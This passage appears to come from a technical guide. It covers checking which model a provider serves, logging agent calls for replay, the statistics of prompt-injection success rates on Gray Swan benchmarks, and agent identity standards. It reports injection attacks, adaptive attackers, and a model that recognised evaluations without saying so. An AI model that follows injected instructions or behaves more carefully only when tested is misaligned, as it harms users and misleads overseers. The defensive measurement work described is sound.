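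If the provider and the customer had identical deterministic systems, the customer could rerun a request and compare the tokens, but their hardware and software usually differ. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem but are far too slow for routine use. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

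TOPLOC uses fingerprints instead. Every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model, recomputes the values and counts the differences. Large values are less sensitive to rounding, so an honest provider should still pass even if its GPUs differ from the verifier's.

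In the tests with different hardware and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches out of 128, below the limit of 38. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, runs had at least 67 mismatches. This matters because a provider's hidden prompt could conflict with the company's standing rules. TOPLOC also caught every change of model, but the margin for 8-bit precision was narrow. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be harder to detect.

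The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the right model over it to produce valid fingerprints. If the mail assistant used such a provider, the cheap model would choose the recipient.

DiFR closes much of this gap by checking the choice of tokens. The provider and the verifier share the seed, so both add the same noise to the scores. The verifier works out which token should have won and measures how far the provider's token fell short:

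gap = winning token's total − provider's token's total

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. With the seed from the earlier example, the tool call should have the highest total at temperature 1, at 2.6. A provider that returned the refusal, which totals 2.3, would have a gap of 0.3. Rounding can cause an occasional small gap, so the verifier averages over many tokens. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched for honest providers. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler reduction in the precision of the stored keys and values.

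The verifier needs the model's weights and the provider's sampling details. Spot checks are easy at temperature zero because the verifier doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests. Random checks of ordinary traffic are harder to evade. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of computers run by strangers, used TOPLOC for random checks. The operators of those computers did not know which outputs the project would check, and they lost rewards if an output failed.

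Customers of closed models do not have the weights, so they have to judge from the outputs which model they are getting. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate on honest services was at most 6.9%. At that rate, a company running independent monthly audits would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the audit before accusing the provider.

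Hidden system prompts make an agent's text output a poor guide to which model it is running. *AgentProv* (2026) found that tests based on text output wrongly flagged honest providers because they had added their own system prompts. Its method compares which tools a model chooses in a set of test situations, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs evaluated. Some changes remain hard to detect from outside. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether an audit can detect quantisation depends on the model and the test question.

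The provider could also supply evidence without revealing the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies verifiable computation to a small share of requests and reports a throughput loss below 1%. But a customer can use this only if the provider adopts it.

### What to record for a replay

Most companies cannot make their provider's model deterministic. They can still record enough to establish what happened and to repeat the decisive step under similar conditions. The harness should save the following for every call to the model:

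| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The complete context, with roles and tool descriptions | The chat shows only part of it, and compaction may have changed the rest |
| The complete output, with token probabilities if available | It shows what the agent did even if no rerun repeats it, and probabilities reveal near ties |
| Each tool result and the time it arrived | Mailboxes and web pages change |
| The provider, host and exact model version | The same product name can refer to different models |
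| Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and reasoning settings | The chosen token depends on them, and the log should note any that the provider ignores |
| Request ID and system fingerprint | The provider can look up the request, and a new fingerprint points to a changed configuration |
| Versions of the harness, its prompts and its memory files | The company may have caused the change itself |

A company that runs its own model should also record the numerical precision, the attention implementation, the versions of the inference engine and GPU software, the type and number of GPUs, and a checksum of the weights. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does.

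OpenAI recommends logging request IDs and pinning the model version, which means requesting a dated version instead of a general name that may later point to another model. Pinning works only while the provider offers that version. For example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.1-codex on 23 July 2026, after which nobody could rerun an incident on that model through OpenAI's service. The recorded output would then be the only direct evidence of what the model produced.

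A replay should use the recorded tool results and have no access to the live mail server, or the investigator may send the contract a second time. Replaying one call at a time is also better than restarting the whole session, because an agent left to continue by itself might choose a different tool at the third step. The log would contain no result for that tool, and the two sessions could no longer be compared. If each request is self-contained, as in Codex, the saved context is enough to rerun a single call.

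A different answer on the rerun does not show that the log is wrong. The investigator can repeat the same call many times to see how often the forbidden action occurs, and can check the saved context to see whether the rule was there when the assistant acted.

These records contain every email the assistant read, so they need at least as much protection as the mailbox. Removing personal details makes them safer to keep but changes the tokens, so a replay of the edited text may no longer reproduce the incident. One solution is to strictly limit access to the complete records and delete them after a short period, keeping only edited copies, unless someone reports an incident first.

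## Measuring attack and failure rates when outputs vary

Suppose the mail assistant breaks its rule in 5% of runs when an employee asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A developer who tries the request once has a 95% chance of seeing a refusal, and one who tries it ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing no violation. A single pass is compatible with almost any failure rate. The developer learns more from a single violation, which proves that the agent can break the rule.

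Many test suites rerun a failed test in case something unrelated, such as a slow network, caused the failure. If an agent breaks a rule in 30% of runs and the suite allows three tries, the test passes 97% of the time. For security rules, the suite should count every run, including the failures it would normally discard.

### Success within k attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, where an attempt is an attacker's email or an ordinary request that might go wrong. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

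probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. An outsider who can email the employee every day gets many attempts, so the success rate for one attempt understates the risk from that person.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many people. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the test report published with the model), Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it. If a thousand agents each had a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one would.

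Benchmarks often report the attack success rate at k, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Published rates for different values of k make it possible to check the formula. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts:

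1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 = 38%

The actual figure was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older Gray Swan results for up to 100 attempts, and the formula is even less accurate for those.

| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
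| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that 10 of a benchmark's 100 scenarios are weak, with attacks succeeding on 24% of attempts, and the other 90 are strong, with attacks succeeding on 0.8%.

One attempt: 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 0.8% = 3.1%

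Within 15 attempts, weak scenarios: 1 − 0.76^15 = 98.4%

Within 15 attempts, strong scenarios: 1 − 0.992^15 = 11.4%

All scenarios: 0.1 × 98.4% + 0.9 × 11.4% = 20.1%

These invented groups almost exactly reproduce both of Sol's figures. Most of the successes come from the weak scenarios, and once an attacker has broken one of those, further successes there do not raise the rate at k. Unequal difficulty is therefore enough to explain the gap, but many other mixtures would fit equally well, so the example does not show how Sol's scenarios actually differ.

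Anthropic's results for Opus 5 contain a more direct example. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The formula would convert the overall rate into a 66% chance of breaking a scenario within 200 attempts, but the attacker broke only one of the 14.

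Attempts can also depend on one another within a scenario. On a fully deterministic server, sending the same email in the same context 100 times has the same result as sending it once, so the formula can overestimate the chance of success. It can underestimate that chance when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

A defender should therefore measure the rate at k directly and look at the results for each scenario. If the mail assistant resembles one of the ten weak scenarios, its owner faces a rate of 24% per attempt rather than the average of 3.1%. The breakdown also shows which scenarios to fix.

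### What a clean result allows

A measured rate is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it. For example, if the assistant breaks a rule in 3 of 100 independent runs, the estimate is 3% and the 95% interval is about 1.0% to 8.5% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions).

When a test finds no failures, there is a simple shortcut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

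(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. In Chen's test of pinned rules after compaction, each of the seven models had no violations in 27 episodes, which is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 11% for any one model. Pooling all 189 episodes lowers the bound to 1.6%, but only for the average over those models and tasks. One model's rate could be well above that.

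A developer can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many runs are needed to support a claim. The table gives the number of independent runs needed for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the true failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | About 470 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
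| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,000 |

The developer should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who tests until the numbers look good will report a bound that is too low.

Detecting a small difference in failure rates between two versions can take thousands of runs. Suppose a new system prompt halves the true violation rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 runs of each version. Small changes in published tables are therefore often due to chance. In one computer-use test, Opus 5's measured attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned a safeguard on. The difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic correctly describes as indistinguishable from noise.

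### More scenarios or more attempts

Repeated attempts on one scenario provide less information than the same number of attempts on different scenarios. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size. If each scenario gets m attempts and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

effective sample size = total attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

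In the two-group example, ρ is about 0.16. With 200 attempts on each of 40 such scenarios, a test's 8,000 attempts estimate the average rate over similar scenarios only about as precisely as 240 independent attempts would. Ten attempts on each of 800 scenarios, also 8,000 in total, would be about as precise as 3,300 independent attempts. The developer should therefore vary the task, the sender and the wording before repeating any one case hundreds of times. Repetition is still needed to learn what a persistent attacker could do in a particular scenario.

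### Prompt-injection results for recent models

The system card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, uses an enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. These are the success rates when Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
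| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may add their own safeguards. The differences in rates are large enough that any such safeguards probably don't change the overall comparison.

The figures are less suited to comparing system cards. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with its blocking classifiers switched on. These classifiers pass some requests to an older model.

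**Type of tool.** Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when it operated a computer through its screen. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Earlier models showed a similar difference. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate through the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A low rate for coding is therefore weak evidence that attacks will rarely succeed against an assistant that clicks through a webmail page.

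**Safeguards.** Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its prompt-injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browser use, it tested auto mode, which adds the classifier that reviews actions. Each browser-use scenario had 10 attempts, and each of the other scenarios had 200.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
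|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios. They would help considerably against an attacker who gets one try, but one with 200 tries would still succeed in almost every scenario unless the defender noticed the failed attempts.

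No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios, but the success rate over similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.7%. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. Safeguards with the same purpose can also differ greatly in strength. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

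### Which model and settings the test measured

Some of the results for Fable 5.1 come from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system has the older model answer requests that a classifier flags for cybersecurity content. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, nor did any of the 2,826 it answered with the stronger attacker.

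By the rule of three, those counts would put Fable 5.1's own rate below about 0.8% and 0.1%, but the classifier did not choose requests at random. It may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones, so the zeros do not show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted attacks. A company that uses Fable 5.1 gets the combined system, so the combined rate is the one that matters to it.

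A wrong setting can distort a result far more than chance does. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let Claude 5 models reason before acting, because the default in Anthropic's API had changed. Extra runs would not have revealed the mistake. For Opus 5 in computer use, the published rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in the corrected September test. That test also included requests that Opus 4.8 answered, so the mislabelling may not account for the whole difference.

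A new version can also improve on the reported tests and get worse elsewhere. Anthropic states that Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became less resistant to instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This matters for the mail assistant because an employee may paste a stranger's email into the chat. The stranger's text then arrives in a user message, and a test that delivers attacks only through fetched emails would miss the problem.

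Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which has a section on prompt injection. A company that deploys Fable 5.2 should start from that section and not assume that the rates for 5.1 still apply.

### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks. Developers can train models against them, directly or through similar examples, while real attackers can try others. In a January 2025 test of agent hijacking, another name for indirect prompt injection, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the strongest attack in the existing test set succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, which red teamers developed for the test, succeeded 81% of the time.

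The coding tests in the Fable 5.1 card repeat this comparison with current models. Gray Swan's attacker, called Shade, is an automated system that improves its attacks through search and training. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions ran on the same 40 scenarios, and these are the rates per attempt without probes:

| Model, with thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
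|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The ranking changed as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but did much worse against the stronger one. A company that used the earlier test to choose between the two models would have relied on a ranking that didn't hold against the stronger attacker.

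Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic, because it trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they are weaker for widely used products, because an attacker can buy the same assistant and practise on a private copy without alerting anyone.

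Public challenges have the same limitation as fixed attack sets, even when they attract thousands of attempts. In one, all of about 6,000 attempts on a single assistant failed. If those attempts were independent samples of future attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%. But many participants probably tried similar ideas, so the effective number of samples is smaller. The failures are evidence that casual attacks seldom work on that assistant with the model and configuration it had at the time. They give no bound for a specialist with better methods, or for the same assistant after a change of model or tools. In the September coding test, about 7,800 of the earlier attacker's 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 failed, but the stronger attacker then succeeded nine times out of ten.

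Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use because they can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated without writing this down. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack and failure rates will be too low.

### The chance that every run succeeds

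Attack tests ask whether anything goes wrong in k attempts. For ordinary work, the employee wants to know whether the assistant will get the task right every time. If each run succeeds with probability q and the runs are independent:

probability that all k runs succeed = q^k

An assistant that files each morning's mail correctly 98% of the time has a 67% chance of doing so on all 20 working days of a month. Developers' capability results can obscure this because many report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run has a 70% chance of success, pass@k for five runs is 99.8%, while the chance that all five succeed is 17%. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep one that works, but not for an agent that sends email, because the emails from failed runs are sent too.

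Unequal difficulty also affects this figure, making it higher than the formula predicts. If half of the tasks always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is 90%, and the formula gives a 0.9^8 = 43% chance of eight runs without a failure. The true average over tasks is 58%, because the easy half never fails. The harder tasks have only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight runs, so an employee who mostly needs those will find the assistant much less reliable than the average.

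To estimate the figure for one task, a developer can run it n times, count the c successes and calculate how many groups of k runs contain only successes:

estimate = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, this gives 56 ÷ 120 = 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, but that method overestimates slightly on average when there are few runs.

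The developer should measure reliability and security separately because a safeguard can improve one while worsening the other. The developer should also test permitted tasks, as Chen did with pinned rules, and repeat those tests whenever a safeguard changes, running them enough times to detect whether the safeguard now blocks permitted tasks.

### When the judge also varies

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a run failed. For the mail rule, a program can check the recipient's domain and give the same verdict each time. Anthropic's browser test also uses a program to check whether an injection succeeded. Checking other rules, such as a ban on revealing confidential plans, requires interpreting the text, and developers often use another LLM as the judge.

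Let s be the share of real violations that the judge catches and f the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose s is 95% and f is 1%. If the true violation rate is 30%, the measured rate is 29.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the judge's alarms are false. A judge that works well when violations are frequent can therefore be useless for confirming that they are rare.

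A developer who knows s and f can correct the estimate:

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

But s and f are also estimates from a sample. Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries they compared, but by the rule of three, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. When violations are very rare, it is more practical to have a person read every run the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Reading only the flagged runs would remove the false alarms but not find the violations the judge missed.

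An LLM judge can also change its verdict when it reads the same transcript again. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three would cut the error rate to 2.8%. Voting doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time, so it would probably not have helped with the judge in Chen's tests that marked every rule as lost.

Some grading errors depend on what the judge is told about the text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Removing model names from transcripts before grading is an easy way to avoid this. It matters more to keep the judge's model, prompt and settings fixed when comparing two versions of an agent, because a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent.

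The same problem arises when a company uses an LLM to scan its code for vulnerabilities. If the scanner finds a flaw in 40% of runs, a single scan misses it 60% of the time, and five independent scans all miss it about 8% of the time. Each scan may also add new false reports for someone to check. An average detection rate can mislead here as well, because a scanner might always find one flaw and never find another, and more scans would not help with the second. The company can plant known flaws in a copy of the code, scan it repeatedly with the same settings, and record the detection rate for each flaw and the number of false reports per scan.

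## Which identity an agent acts under

Suppose the mail assistant has sent a contract to an outside lawyer, and an investigator later reads the mail server's log. If the assistant used the employee's login, the log shows only that the employee sent the email. The entry would look the same if the employee had typed the message, or if the assistant had followed a stranger's instructions.

Identification is a claim to be a particular person or program, such as an account name. Authentication is the proof of that claim, and authorisation determines what the authenticated party may do. Attribution is working out afterwards who took an action. When two people share a password, the mail server can authenticate the account and authorise an email correctly, but nobody can attribute the email to one of them.

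### Four arrangements

The assistant may act under **the employee's own login**, either because the employee gives it a password or because they run it on a laptop under their own user account. NIST's *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) describes both practices as common. The assistant can then reach everything the employee can, which may include the payroll system and shared drives as well as mail. To cut it off, an administrator has to change the password and end the employee's sessions, which also interrupts the employee. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action they deny. For example, an employee who sent the contract personally could claim that the assistant sent it.

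An agent can act under a **shared service account**, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose 500 employees have mail assistants that all use one account called "mail-assistant". That account needs access to all 500 mailboxes, and only the harness keeps one employee's assistant out of another's mail. If a bug in the harness lets an assistant request the wrong employee's mail, the mail server will allow it, because the account has access to every mailbox.

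Teams often choose this arrangement because a suitable account already exists. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team launches in a hurry on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and changes to suppliers' bank details, and the agent has no named sponsor to answer for them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), agents are riskier than service accounts because agents choose their actions at run time from inputs the developer never saw, and because they can delegate to other agents.

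An agent can act under its own identity, with its own account and credentials. An administrator can then give it less access than the employee it assists has, and can disable it without affecting anyone else. This suits an agent that works without a person directing it, such as one that checks server logs overnight.

Giving an agent its own identity is less suitable when it serves several people, because the receiving system checks only the agent's permissions. If a finance assistant can read the salary file, a colleague who cannot open that file might get its contents by asking the assistant. This is the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described using the example of a compiler.

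An agent can present its own identity together with proof that a particular user has given it limited authority. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a token with one field for the user and another for the agent. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, an agent can also make requests as a named user. Kubernetes then applies that user's permissions and records both identities.

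| Arrangement | Identity the mail server receives | What a compromised assistant can reach | How to cut it off | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The employee | Everything the employee can reach | Change the password and end the employee's sessions | The employee |
| Shared service account | "mail-assistant" | All 500 mailboxes | Disable the account, which stops all 500 assistants | The shared account |
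| Own identity | One assistant | Whatever the company granted that assistant | Disable that assistant | The assistant |
| Own identity plus delegation | One assistant acting for one employee | What the employee delegated to it | Withdraw the delegation or disable the assistant | Both |

Delegation fits the mail assistant best, but the mail server has to support it. If the server's log has room for only one name, the company loses much of the benefit. Delegation also does not stop the assistant from sending the contract if the employee has delegated the right to send mail to any address. If a stranger's email caused the assistant to act, the log will contain the employee's name and the assistant's but not the stranger's, so the investigator can find the stranger's part only from the harness's record of the context.

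### Proving identity without a stored password

An assistant with its own identity still has to prove it. Developers often use an API key for this, a long string that the program sends with each request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has the key can use it. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs. Moving the key to a password store leaves a similar problem, because the assistant then needs a credential for the store.

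Workload identity avoids the stored secret. A workload is a running program, and the platform it runs on can vouch for it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the properties that SPIRE checks. For the mail assistant, the process would work like this:

1. An administrator registers a name for the assistant and lists the properties its process must have. These can include the user ID it runs under, its Kubernetes service account, details of the cloud machine and the digest of its container image, which is a checksum of the packaged software.
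2. The assistant starts and asks the SPIRE program on the same machine for a credential. It presents no password.
3. That program gets the properties of the process from the operating system and the platform, and compares them with the registration. A rogue process on the same machine can also ask, but it will not get the credential unless its properties match.
4. SPIRE issues a signed credential that contains the assistant's name and expires soon, often within minutes. It replaces the credential automatically before then.
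5. The mail server verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, checks the expiry time and looks up what that name may do.

The credential can be a certificate or a signed token. With a certificate, the assistant also proves that it holds the matching private key, which it never sends. An ordinary signed token works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. NIST recommends techniques, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), that tie a token to a key held by the rightful sender.

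A stolen token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief at most ten minutes of access, compared with up to a year for an API key that lasts a year. But a short lifetime does not help if the attacker controls the assistant itself, because SPIRE keeps renewing the assistant's credential. Prompt injection can give an attacker this control without stealing anything, and every identity check still passes because the right process is running the right code.

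*AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production with OAuth, the standard many services use to give programs limited access through tokens. This shows that the approach can work, though a small company without a team to run such infrastructure may find it much harder. Some of the connections between the standards are also unfinished. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the method for using SPIFFE to authenticate programs to OAuth servers is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

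### When it is still the same agent

If the registration includes the image digest, a rebuilt assistant gets no credential until someone approves the new build. However, the image may not contain the parts that affect behaviour most. The model often runs on a provider's servers, and the harness may load the system prompt and memory files only when it starts. A company could switch to a summarising model that loses more rules, as some models did in Chen's tests, without changing the assistant's SPIFFE credential.

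*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a stricter check. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can measure the software loaded into it. The design binds this measurement to the token for each class of action, so a compromised host process cannot reuse the token. The measurement would still not cover a model on a provider's servers unless the provider supplied its own measurement.

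Tying identity to every component would cause a different problem. Memory files can change daily, so the assistant would become a new agent each morning and its history would be split across many names. It is more practical to keep one name and record the version of each component beside it. The company can then decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

| What changes | Same name? | What the company should do |
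|---|---|---|
| Model, including the one that writes summaries | Yes | Rerun the security tests, because the old failure rates may no longer apply |
| System prompt | Yes | Review the new text and rerun the tests |
| Memory files | Yes | Save the version used for each call, since reviewing every edit is impractical |
| Tools | Yes | Review the permissions before the new tool goes live |
| Owner | Yes | Suspend the agent until a new owner accepts responsibility |
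| Purpose | No | Register a new agent with permissions for the new task |

An agent needs an owner because nobody can discipline or sue the agent itself. The owner, Bradshaw's named sponsor, would answer for how the company set up the assistant, including its permissions and system prompt. The employee answers for the tasks they give it. If the employee asked the assistant to send the contract to the lawyer, the two may share responsibility, since the owner did not restrict the credential to internal addresses. If a stranger's email caused the assistant to send it, the employee may have done nothing wrong. The company can use a log with both names to find out whom to ask, though the log does not settle who is liable.

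### The NIST concept paper

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the project's scope in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments by 2 April.

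The project would cover agents within organisations, with possible use cases in office work, security analysis and software development. It leaves out LLMs that work only from their training data or from retrieved documents, and also external agents from untrusted sources. The mail assistant's connection to the company's mail server is therefore in scope, while a supplier's agent that writes to the assistant is not. The paper lists six candidate standards:

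| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect agents to tools, using OAuth for authorisation |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that carry access rights |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on information about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Identify and authenticate the agent's process |
| System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) | Create, update and remove identities across systems |
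| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Decide access from the attributes of users and resources |

Most of these cover only part of the problem. SCIM, for example, can remove an agent's account from several systems, but it doesn't authenticate the agent or control what it may do.

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how to keep tamper-proof logs, how to link an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. Perhaps the hardest question is how to give an agent only the access its task needs, known as least privilege, when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A company can write a short list of permissions for the mail assistant, but it would have to guess which ones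 an agent needs for a task like "find out why the website is slow".

The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November. In one of them, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the identity software company SpruceID favours a unique identifier for each agent, with keys that the owning organisation manages. In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST similarly said that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

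On 15 September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026), and on 27 October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Galluzzo's abstract mentions next steps but still describes the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet published the project description, and the practice guide, which the concept paper names as the final product, would come after that. For now, a company deploying agents has to work from the existing standards.

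### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Many identity specialists think the existing standards are enough if people combine them properly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft whose authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, takes this position. It describes how to apply or extend existing standards and defines no new protocols. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of the draft's authors argues that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because agents are workloads and earlier proposals had reinvented token formats and credential lifecycles that already work at large scale.

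SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* summarises the first version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft, from March. That version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and required each agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. The article's title overstates the draft's standing, because in March it was only a proposal from its authors. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and is developing it under the name AIMS, but it is not yet a standard.

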